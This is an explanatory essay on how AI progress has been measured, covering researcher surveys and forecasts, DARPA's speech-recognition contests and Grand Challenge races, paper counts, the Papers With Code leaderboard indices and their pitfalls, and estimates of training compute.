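The reply makes steady progress consistent with rapidly growing inputs, but it undermines the predicted date. A thousandfold increase in inputs is three tenfold steps. If those three steps covered 5% of the distance, the remaining 95% needs 57 more. Before 2012 each step took almost seven years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models has since grown about 4.4 times a year, or tenfold every year and a half. At that speed 57 steps take 89 years instead of 380. If the first three steps covered 10%, the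 remaining 27 take 42 years and end in 2054. Such growth is unlikely to last that long, since its cost would outgrow the economy, but the calculation shows that the date depends on who pays for the computers. The arrival of companies therefore matters a great deal, even if researchers work no better than before.

The reply also implies a prediction for the present. Fourteen years of growth at 4.4 times a year amounts to nine tenfold increases, so a subfield that stood at 5% in 2012 should now be at about 20%, and one that stood at 10% should be at about 40%. Robotic grasping may well have done no better than that, but language seems to have done much better. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that there was still far to go on deeper question answering. Erdil notes that a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not include question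 answering, reading comprehension, programming or mathematics, and that these had become AI's most conspicuous abilities by 2025. He thinks extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level and badly for those it can't do at all. Several of Hanson's respondents gave answers under 1%, and they were describing tasks that AI couldn't yet do at all.

Xu and Shulman favored the view that perceived progress is concentrated near the end. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and their brains are within a factor of ten of ours in size. Yet most people would probably place an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities well short of 90% of the way to human level. If Xu and Shulman are right, a low percentage is little help in predicting how long the rest will take, and veteran researchers can judge past progress accurately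 but still be poor guides to when AI will reach human level.

### How later judgements have fared

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers directly when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

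Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved by 12 years. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023, the first round after chatbots had become widely popular. Revisions like this show that AI advanced faster than researchers had expected, but not that it advanced faster than before, because a steady pace that they had underestimated would have produced the same revision.

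The inconsistency Hanson complained about also persists. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave 2098 as the date when all occupations could be automated, 56 years later than their date for all tasks. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the difference. Answers that differ by half a century depending on the wording can't settle whether the pace of progress changed within a single decade.

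Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that opened on 20 April 2026. One question concerned the longest software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the best model could complete 80% of the time. The figure was then an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected over eight months had happened in 18 days. A single result can partly depend on when a model is released, but the experts had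 clearly not expected such a large jump so soon.

Their long-range views were much more cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. To qualify, a system had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question also asked people to predict what other panellists would say, a format that has caused problems before. After criticism from the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report it had presented in *Introducing LEAP*, because the report had treated predictions about the panel's views as ordinary probabilities.

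The shift of research to companies has made it harder to find the right people to survey. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading academic venues in 2023, and analyzed 1,580 replies. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Hanson could meet many of the people who knew his old field best at one conference in 2012, whereas the 2024 mailing list left out many of those who had seen the newest systems.

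## DARPA's speech tests and driverless car races

Hanson had to rely on researchers' memories because few AI subfields had measured their progress. Speech recognition was an exception, because the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began testing speech programs in the late 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes this as a move from organic to formal evaluation.

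In organic evaluation, researchers judge each other's work through peer review, citations and their choice of which ideas to take up. They weigh many qualities, such as novelty, accuracy, cost and simplicity, and may need years to agree. In formal evaluation, an organiser picks a task and a scoring method, then gives every team a score. Most sciences use both. Microbiologists can argue over a theory about a bacterium for a decade, but a drug based on it has to pass a clinical trial.

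### Funding AI without a score

DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades afterwards sent two or three million dollars a year to leading AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. Koch and Peterson think organic evaluation failed there because the groups disagreed about what they were trying to build, so a success by one group's standards meant little to the others. John McCarthy at Stanford thought intelligence rested on formal logic, Marvin Minsky at MIT expected it to emerge from many limited modules, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon wanted to imitate human thought.

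Computers were also too weak for realistic problems, so researchers demonstrated their programs on puzzles and virtual worlds of toy blocks. The number of possibilities a program must consider can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem, so a program that solved a small puzzle might never solve a large one. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether a program was a step forward or a dead end.

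According to a history the agency commissioned, DARPA's programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work they paid for, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" about each other's failings. Managers could still watch how nervous a speaker was and whether the other researchers were paying attention. From this they might tell which project was in trouble, but not how fast the field was moving.

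Koch and Peterson interviewed some of the officials who later introduced formal tests and so had reason to remember the earlier period as a mess. But the commissioned history supports the officials' account, and McCarthy himself pleaded for more rigorous evaluation in a 1984 address to fellow AI researchers.

### The shared-task method

Speech researchers had a credibility problem. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the field received little money for most of the next 17 years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show immediately what the agency was getting for its money. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987.

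Under this shared-task method, DARPA chose the task, and the teams trained their programs on a common set of recordings with correct transcripts. They then ran the programs on new recordings whose transcripts the organisers had withheld, so a program that had only memorised the training material would do badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored every team's output in the same way, and the teams had to explain their methods to each other. The linguist Mark Liberman, in a conference abstract for the American science association AAAS (2011), says the method began as insurance against fraud. He thinks its most important effects may have been easier entry for newcomers and faster communication between scientists.

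The first contest was between Carnegie Mellon and the company BBN Technologies. Carnegie Mellon's program followed rules that people had written, while BBN's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. BBN won narrowly, and when DARPA invited five more teams the next year, the statistical method won easily. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", so reviewers looking for new ideas would have had little reason to favour them.

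### Word error rate

The usual score is the word error rate (WER), measured against a reference transcript that people have made:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the meeting starts at nine on Monday" and the program writes "the meeting started at nine Monday morning". The program substituted "started" for "starts", deleted "on" and inserted "morning", which makes three errors in seven words, or 43%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

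The measure counts every error equally. A program that changed only "nine" to "five" would score 14%, much better than 43%, but its user would miss the meeting. Researchers knew the measure was crude but accepted it because they could use it to choose between rival methods, which years of argument had failed to settle.

### What the error rates show

NIST kept replacing its tasks with harder ones. A chart in NIST's *Speech to Text* covers tests from 1988 to 2003. In the first tests, people read aloud from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Vocabularies then grew to 5,000 and 20,000 words, and the tests moved on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Error rates fell on one task and started high again on the next, so no single curve shows progress in speech recognition as a whole, and averaging each year's results could make the programs appear to be getting worse.

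Comparing results within one task is fairer. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (1998) that the lowest error rate on news broadcasts fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. At that pace, errors would halve every 3.8 years. But a hidden test needs new recordings each time, and clearer speakers in those recordings would also lower the error rate. Computing time mattered too. Programs that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording got no lower than 16.1% in 1998, almost the same as the previous year's best.

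NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* last lists a test on telephone conversations in autumn 2004, and the tests in that series from 2005 to 2009 covered only meetings. Speech researchers often describe these years as a plateau that ended when deep neural networks arrived around 2011. Without new telephone tests, the NIST series can't show whether error rates on telephone conversations had stopped falling.

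Progress can also stop because a task is nearly finished. Papers With Code 2's *Speech Recognition on WSJ eval92*, which covers a test of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, lists two programs from April and September 2021, both with an error rate of 1.3%, or about one word in 77. At this level, mistakes in the reference transcript can matter as much as mistakes by the program.

Companies later used NIST's telephone test to claim that their systems could transcribe speech as well as people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers measured the error rate of professional transcribers at 5.9% on Switchboard, a set of calls between strangers, and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. They claimed that their system had reached the human level. Five months later, IBM researchers measured human performance again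 for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and disagreed. They thought parity was within reach on Switchboard, though no one had achieved it yet, and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

The two companies could disagree because a human error rate depends on how carefully the humans work. Microsoft wanted to measure professionals' ordinary work, so it sent the calls through its usual process, in which one person transcribes and a second corrects. Like the program, the transcribers heard short fragments from one side of the conversation, so they lost much of the context that helps people understand each other.

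IBM also found that moving from Switchboard to the more casual speech in CallHome lowered its programs' accuracy more than that of expert transcribers. Nearly all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard.

By then the test was no longer hidden either. The recordings came from a March 2000 evaluation, so for 16 years anyone could have tried design choices on them and kept the ones that worked. BBN and AT&T had already submitted corrected runs within a week of the first results (NIST, 2000). Reusing the same recordings makes it easy to compare programs from different years, but some of the improvement may not carry over to other calls.

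These series also can't show how DARPA's intervention affected the pace of speech research. The contests gave researchers a new incentive and produced the first regular measurements at the same time, so there is no earlier series for comparison. In a history published by AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, Liberman and Wayne credit the contests but also steady funding, larger collections of data and rapidly improving computers. Wayne's willingness to credit other factors is worth taking seriously because he had run the contests himself.

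### The Grand Challenge

DARPA used a simpler score for driverless vehicles. It offered $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005 for the fastest vehicle to cross a desert course on its own within ten hours. The distances in the table come from DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) and DARPA's (2006) report to Congress on the second race.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
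| Course length (miles) | 142 | 132 |
| Vehicles at the start | 13 | 23 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 |
| Longest distance (miles) | 7.4 | 132 |
| Median distance (miles) | 0.75 | 26 |
| All vehicles together (miles) | 29 | 1,112 |
| Miles driven per vehicle that failed to finish | 2.2 | 62 |

Hall's figures of 7.3 and 131.2 miles are close to these. Four of the five finishers met the time limit. The fifth, a large truck named TerraMax, spent the night in the desert and averaged 10.2 miles an hour, which means almost 13 hours of driving.

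The best distance rose from 7.4 to 132 miles in 19 months, a doubling time of about four and a half months. That figure means very little, because the winners reached the end of the course, so nobody knows how far they could have gone, and the miles were not equally hard. In Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004), DARPA's Thomas Strat says the 2004 course became much more difficult after the first five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback. The results fit his account, since four vehicles got past mile five and all of them had stopped by mile 7.4. Vehicles can go much further on an easy course. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, which had gone furthest in 2004, covered 200 miles by circling a 1.5-mile track in July 2005, according to *Sandstorm robot makes unprecedented 200-mile autonomous run* (2005).

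The last row of the table divides the total distance by the number of vehicles that failed to complete the course, which avoids the problem of the finish line. This ratio improved about 27-fold, but it still treats every mile as equally dangerous and compares two different fields of entrants. Applications rose from 106 to 195 between the races, and DARPA chose its 23 starters in 2005 after watching videos, visiting 118 teams and holding an eight-day qualifying event. Some of the improvement therefore came from having more teams to choose from.

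Two races are also too few to show when the progress happened. In March 2004 Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* described the technology as light years ahead of where it had been a year earlier, although Sandstorm had covered only 5% of the course. The university was praising its own team, but the claim is plausible. Sandstorm misjudged a bend by six inches, and most of the work needed to get a vehicle round a bend is done by the time it comes that close. If so, the distances covered understate progress before the first race and overstate it afterwards.

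### New techniques or more miles

The AI researcher who dismissed the race result to Hall had a reasonable argument. If science is a stock of knowledge that others can build on, a team adds little by assembling familiar parts and adjusting them until they work on a desert road. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, was a standard diesel Volkswagen with laser range finders on its roof and six computers in its trunk. Its software relied on established methods from probability and machine learning, although the team said it had also developed some new ones. DARPA conceded that safe driving in all environments, including cities, remained unsolved.

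Hall replied that most technological progress consists of new combinations of known parts, and that people care whether a machine works. A simple calculation shows why he has a point: better integration can make a practically impossible task feasible without any new parts. Suppose a vehicle has a 90% chance of getting through any given mile. It will complete a 2.5-mile course 77% of the time, but a 132-mile course only about once in a million attempts. If better integration raises the chance per mile to 99%, those figures become 98% and 27%.

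The qualifying events fit this pattern. In 2004, eight of 21 teams completed a course of about 1.4 miles, and in 2005, 23 of 43 completed a 2.5-mile course at least once. Results improved dramatically only over long distances, while the improvement over short ones was modest, perhaps partly because the second course was longer.

Ranking vehicles by distance can also overlook an important invention. Team DAD, a small team from California, entered a vehicle with a rotating sensor that used 64 lasers to scan in every direction. DARPA singled out the sensor as novel, and similar ones later became common on self-driving cars. The vehicle stopped after 26 miles and came twelfth, but a judge looking for new ideas would have ranked it much higher. The choice between distance and novelty depends on whether one wants to know what vehicles can do now or what they may be able to do in ten years.

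The race supports Hall's view of progress more strongly than his view of academia. A Stanford professor led the winning team, and Carnegie Mellon's entries came second and third. Volkswagen engineers also helped by modifying Stanley, and sponsors paid many of the bills because DARPA did not let teams use government contracts to cover their costs. But academics could concentrate on results once a prize depended on them. The speech contests had changed incentives similarly almost three decades before companies came to dominate AI research. If an emphasis on results speeds up progress, some of the speed-up that Hall expected from industry should have happened while universities still led.

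Measuring progress was not DARPA's main purpose. Its director, Anthony Tether, said in Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) that it had not mattered whether anyone finished the first race, because the agency wanted to attract people to the field. After the second race, he compared the result to the Wright brothers' flight, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. The contestants attributed the result to better technology and their growing familiarity with it.

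### The cost of keeping score

Koch and Peterson argue that formal evaluation made AI research faster but also narrower. They searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 and estimated how often researchers wrote about each of five approaches. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to incentives. If researchers need the best score to publish in a prestigious venue, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

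The timing suggests that contests alone did not narrow the field. By Koch and Peterson's own account, researchers developed a wide variety of methods in the 25 years after the first speech contest, and several were about equally accurate. Reviewers still cared about qualities besides accuracy, and nobody had enough data or computing power to give one method a decisive lead. That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest for labelling photographs. Its design closely resembled one from 1989, but its developers had used graphics chips to train a version with 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Unlike most universities, companies could afford to keep training larger networks.

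Paper counts also can't show whether researchers dropped the other methods to avoid risk or because those methods worked less well. Yann LeCun, who designed the 1989 network, took the second view when critics complained in 2017 that deep learning lacked a theory. He compared researchers who stick to methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing the keys are somewhere else.

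Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a chart of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how quickly a program learned. Tables that give only accuracy have largely replaced these charts. This makes the pace of progress harder to measure, because accuracy can improve quickly while programs need far more examples than before, and the tables show only the improvement.

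Whoever designs a test therefore decides which kind of progress people can see. DARPA made that choice for speech and driverless vehicles, with military uses in mind. Companies such as Netflix and Yelp later funded their own contests. Koch and others found that industry and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks AI researchers use.

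## Paper counts and public leaderboards

DARPA had to organise and pay for its contests, but researchers also produce evidence of progress through their ordinary work. Anyone can count the papers they publish and compare the test scores reported in them. This evidence depends on researchers publishing what they do, so it became harder to interpret once companies built most of the leading systems.

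### The first AI Index

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived the AI Index because he thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI. The first edition came out in 2017 and tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings and media mentions. Stanford News's *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* compares the index's purpose to that of gross domestic product (GDP) and the S&P 500 stock index. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates measures of activity ("how much") from measures of technical performance ("how good").

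The most dramatic figures measured activity. The number of AI papers published each year had grown ninefold in 20 years and was approaching 20,000 in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence* (2017). Enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years. At those rates, the number of papers doubled every 6.3 years and enrolment every 5.5 years.

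The two doubling times fit Hanson's objection that the number of papers grows with the number of researchers, whether or not useful progress keeps up. One course is weak evidence of how many people entered the field, but it suggests that papers grew no faster than the number of people who could write them.

A paper count is also a weaker measure than the comparison with GDP suggests. GDP combines cars and haircuts by using the prices people pay for them. Papers have no prices, so the one that introduced AlexNet counts as much as one that nobody read. Weighting papers by citations can partly correct for this, and sometimes reverses a ranking. China had published more AI papers a year than the United States since 2006, but American papers still had about 50% more citation impact after adjustment for field, according to infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial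 Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019).

Shoham's team was open about measuring activity. The first edition combined trends from academia and industry into an "AI Vibrancy Index" of how lively the field was. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators. Experts chose the default weights, but users can change them, so a country's rank depends partly on how much someone thinks a paper matters compared with, say, an investment.

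### Four counts of AI papers

Even as a measure of activity, a paper count depends heavily on which papers it includes. The 2019 edition of the AI Index counted only peer-reviewed papers and found that their number had grown by more than 300%, or a little over fourfold, between 1998 and 2018. The first edition had found more than twice as much growth over almost the same two decades.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used the AI category of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Maganur and Kejriwal collected 12,520 papers from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025.

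| Papers counted | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, first AI Index | 1996–2016 | 9-fold | 6.3 years |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers, 2019 AI Index | 1998–2018 | Over 4-fold | Just under 10 years |
| Web of Science category | About five decades | Not given | 10 years |
| arXiv category | 2021–2025 | 3.6-fold | 2.2 years |

Some of the enormous speed-up in AI research suggested by the first and last rows is probably real. Attendance at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was on course to reach 13,500 in 2019, more than nine times its level in 2012. The number of papers counted by the first AI Index took twenty years to grow as much. But the last row also depends on how willing researchers are to post their papers on one website and how they label them. In 2025, at least 52% of the papers had machine learning, language or computer vision as their main category and AI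 only as an additional one. Without that additional label, they would not have been counted.

### Papers written with AI help

The arXiv count grew by 18% in 2022, 48% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal call the surge a "ChatGPT effect", after the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. The timing fits. ChatGPT drew people and money into AI research and also made papers easier to write, and either change could have raised the count. But easier writing can produce more papers without any increase in research.

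If the paper count had kept growing at 18% a year after 2022, it would have reached about 24,500 in 2025. The actual count was about 20,000 higher, and this excess was 45% of that year's papers. Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that language models helped prepare more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. Even if a tenth of all 2025 papers existed only because of this help, they would account for less than a quarter of the excess. The share of papers written with such help may well be much larger by now, and nobody can tell from a finished paper whether its author would have written it unaided.

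The data also don't show how many researchers there were. The average number of authors per paper rose from 4.4 to 5.5, so the total number of names on papers grew about 4.5-fold while the number of papers grew 3.6-fold. If every name belonged to a different person, papers per researcher would have fallen. But someone who wrote five papers is counted five times, so the total may have grown because people put their names on more papers.

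### Companies in the paper record

Maganur and Kejriwal had a language model sort the papers by their authors' affiliations. The model could not classify about a third of them, so for each year they checked 50 of the unclassified papers by hand and divided the rest in the same proportions.

After this correction, industry-only teams wrote 9.0% of papers in 2021 and 8.7% in 2025. Academic teams wrote about 64% in both years, and joint teams wrote most of the rest. Over the same period, companies extended their lead in notable models until they produced almost all of them, a change that paper counts alone don't show.

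The correction is too crude to show changes from one year to the next. Industry-only papers appear to double between 2023 and 2024, from 1,592 to 3,263. Judging from the totals, three of the 50 papers checked for 2023 came from industry, compared with seven for 2024. If the 2024 sample had also contained three, the increase would have been 56% instead of 105%.

Companies still publish research. Before the correction, their count rose from 729 papers to 2,594. But they have become more secretive about their best systems, and often withhold the training code and the amount of training compute. A company can publish more papers every year while revealing less about the model it sells, so anyone measuring openness by paper counts would wrongly conclude that the company was becoming more open.

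### How Papers With Code collected results

A count of papers doesn't reflect what is in them. According to Coursera's *Papers with Code*, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the website Papers With Code in 2018 to make research easier to find and use. Contributors entered results from papers, and the site arranged them in leaderboards. Each leaderboard covered one task, one dataset and one way of scoring, such as word error rate on a particular set of recordings. It showed which program had the best score and where to find its code.

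Public leaderboards were a low-cost substitute for DARPA's shared tasks, but had weaker controls. Most scores came from the researchers who had built the programs, and the test data were usually public.

When Douglas and Verstyuk downloaded the data in November 2024, the site had 8,858 usable combinations of task and dataset. The earliest result dated from 1998 and the first improvement on a record from 2004. The site opened in 2018, so contributors must have added all the earlier results retrospectively, and they had more reason to look up results on tasks that still interested people. Only 1,106 combinations, one in eight, had ten or more results.

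### Chaining records into an index

Douglas and Verstyuk wanted one number for the whole field, and built it in much the same way as a stock market index. For each new record they calculated a rate of improvement Z:

Z = X/X* − 1 for measures such as accuracy, where higher is better

Z = 1 − X/X* for measures such as error rate, where lower is better

X is the new result and X* is the previous best. The simplest index is the equal-weighted one. Each day, Z is averaged over the benchmarks on which someone set a record that day, and the previous day's index is multiplied by one plus this average.

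Suppose the best programs on three benchmarks have accuracies of 50%, 60% and 80%. On Monday someone raises the first to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. On Tuesday others raise the second to 66%, also a gain of 10%, and the third to 81.6%, a gain of 2%. The "expanding" version in the table divides the total gain by the number of all benchmarks instead of only those with a new record.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Index after both days (start = 1) |
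|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted | 10% / 1 = 10% | (10% + 2%) / 2 = 6% | 1.10 × 1.06 = 1.166 |
| Expanding | 10% / 3 = 3.3% | (10% + 2%) / 3 = 4% | 1.033 × 1.04 = 1.075 |

The average gain across the three benchmarks is 7.3%. The equal-weighted index rises by more than twice as much because it counts Monday's single record as a 10% improvement across the whole field. If all three records had come on the same day, the index would have risen by 7.3%. The same results therefore give different rates of progress depending on when people publish them.

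The choice of score matters at least as much. A program that improves from 90% accuracy to 95% gains 5.6% by the first formula. If the leaderboard lists error rates instead, the same program goes from 10% to 5%, a gain of 50%.

### How selective reporting inflates an index

Most machine learning programs start training from random values, so the same program scores slightly differently each time someone trains it. Suppose its accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the current record is 60%. A team that trains it ten times and reports only the best run will typically get about 60.8%. That counts as a relative gain of 1.3%, although the program is no better. Because a leaderboard keeps only the best result, a lower score on a later attempt doesn't bring the record back down.

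A gain of 1.3% on one benchmark is harmless. But if 100 benchmarks each gain 1.3% on different days, the equal-weighted index is multiplied by 1.013 a hundred times and more than triples, from 1 to 3.6, without any progress. The expanding index rises by only 1.3%.

Douglas and Verstyuk preferred a third version, which divides by the number of benchmarks that entered the data in the past year, so that obsolete ones don't hold the index down permanently. It also gives more weight to benchmarks with many results. If 10 of the 100 benchmarks were new and all had the same number of results, this version would rise by about 14%. It is much less sensitive to lucky runs than the equal-weighted index, but ten times as sensitive as the expanding one.

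Missing results cause a different error. If the best earlier program on the first benchmark had scored 58% but nobody had entered it, the new score of 55% would count as a 10% gain even though it was worse. This error is less likely on a busy leaderboard, because someone will probably enter the stronger result. Seven out of eight leaderboards had fewer than ten results, so many can't have offered much protection.

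### Gains that did not add up

Researchers can make the same error in their papers by comparing a new program with a weak baseline, an older program that is easy to beat. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues examined this in text search research in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009). They collected results published between 1998 and 2008 on test collections from TREC, a series of search contests run by NIST. Researchers had reported improvements, often statistically significant, in dozens of experiments. Yet Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that search technology had improved over the decade.

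The baselines were often worse than the median program in the original contest, and only a handful of the new programs beat the contest's best automatic entry. Each paper could be accurate about its own comparison, but combining the reported gains is a mistake. If ten papers each report a 10% gain over the same old program, multiplying the gains makes search look 2.6 times as good, when the best program may be only 10% better. Even gains over a strong baseline may not add up, because two new techniques may fix the same mistakes.

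This is the clearest evidence that a field can publish steadily while its measured performance does not improve, which is why Hanson's distinction between papers and progress matters in practice. It covers one field over one decade, and other fields, such as speech recognition, did better. The academics in this case had good shared tests, but their incentives still allowed them to publish comparisons with weak baselines. This fits Hall's complaint that academia rewarded looking clever over getting results.

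### What the index found

Douglas and Verstyuk's preferred index doubles every two and a half to three years, about as fast as their measures for language modelling, image classification and chess. The numbers of papers and patents double every ten years over the full period, although patents have kept pace with the benchmarks since 2012.

None of this shows clearly whether companies changed the pace. The index starts in 2009, only about five years before companies took the lead in notable models, and the data for that year contained only 50 benchmarks. Two of the ten jumps marked on Douglas and Verstyuk's chart each come from a single benchmark. Patent records go back further, but companies have more reason than universities to apply for patents, so moving research into industry could produce more patents from the same amount of invention.

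Chess has a better series, because programs earn ratings by playing each other and there is no maximum score. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards in a 1995 textbook. Russell and Norvig extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The ratings show that a public measure could track progress for decades while universities led, but only for a game with clear rules and a winner.

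To explain the trends, Douglas and Verstyuk used a standard economic formula for production:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponents are based on US research firms, which spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten years, which matches the growth in papers and patents.

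The match is less impressive than it looks, because the number of researchers did change. If that number doubled every 20 years, the formula would have output doubling about every seven years, unless productivity fell. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that output grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers, since doubling the number of researchers (L) multiplies output (Y) by 2^0.8, or 1.74. When output is measured in papers, Hanson would agree entirely. The formula also fits papers and patents more closely than it fits benchmark scores, though the series have different lengths and the comparison is rough.

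### The closure of Papers With Code

In January 2025 Douglas and Verstyuk wrote that researchers could continue their index indefinitely, but Meta closed Papers With Code, the site that supplied the data, in late July that year. Meta had bought the site in December 2019, when the company was called Facebook. After the closure, the address led to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the leaderboards disappeared, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota runs a rival site and has an interest in stressing the loss, but Coursera gives the same closure date. The preferred index divides by the number of benchmarks added in the past year, so a frozen copy of the data can't extend it for more than 12 months.

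A company had been funding the field's public record of progress and could stop at any time. The record had also become less complete while it lasted, because its leaderboards linked scores to code and companies sometimes published only the scores.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, launched a new version of the site, which he describes in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). He explained in a forum post, *Reviving Papers with Code*, that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he checked the results himself. At that stage he had included only prominent papers that he knew held records. This selection is sensible for showing the best current model but poor for measuring the pace of progress, which also requires the earlier, weaker results.

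Other leaderboards on Hugging Face use scores uploaded by the models' developers. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports on an October 2026 audit by VIDRAFT, a company whose own model leads 11 of these leaderboards. The audit found that none of 1,108 results on 44 leaderboards was marked as verified. An unverified score can still be correct, but readers have to trust the developer.

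### What paper counts can still show

Paper counts are more useful for comparing topics than for measuring the growth of the whole field. If using AI doubles the number of papers on every topic, the total doubles but each topic's share stays the same. Koch and Peterson used the texts of papers this way to date the rise of deep learning to 2013, and their result doesn't depend on how many papers a researcher writes in a year.

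The arXiv data show a similar shift towards language. Papers with language as their main category rose from 13% of the total in 2022 to 17% in 2023, overtaking those on computer vision. This is good evidence for part of Hall's mechanism, since a company's visible success changed what thousands of researchers worked on within about a year. But the shares don't measure how much those researchers achieved. The language share peaked at 18% in 2024 and fell to 15% in 2025, and few people would take this as evidence that language models had begun to get worse.

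## Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

The benchmark index that Douglas and Verstyuk built begins in 2009, too late to show much of the academic phase. Training compute is one of the few measures that cover both phases. Estimates of it go back to the 1950s, because old papers often describe the program, the data and the machine well enough to estimate how much arithmetic the training took. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance, is much harder to measure. Estimates of its improvement range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year.

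### Estimating training compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. With 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

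Another method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, applies this to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33%:

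2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × (5.5 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting the operations in the network's design gives 4.7 × 10^17, which is very close. Most estimates are rougher. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones. A tenfold error would ruin a comparison between neighbouring years, but it matters much less over the whole academic phase, when training compute rose several billionfold.

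### A faster trend from about 2010

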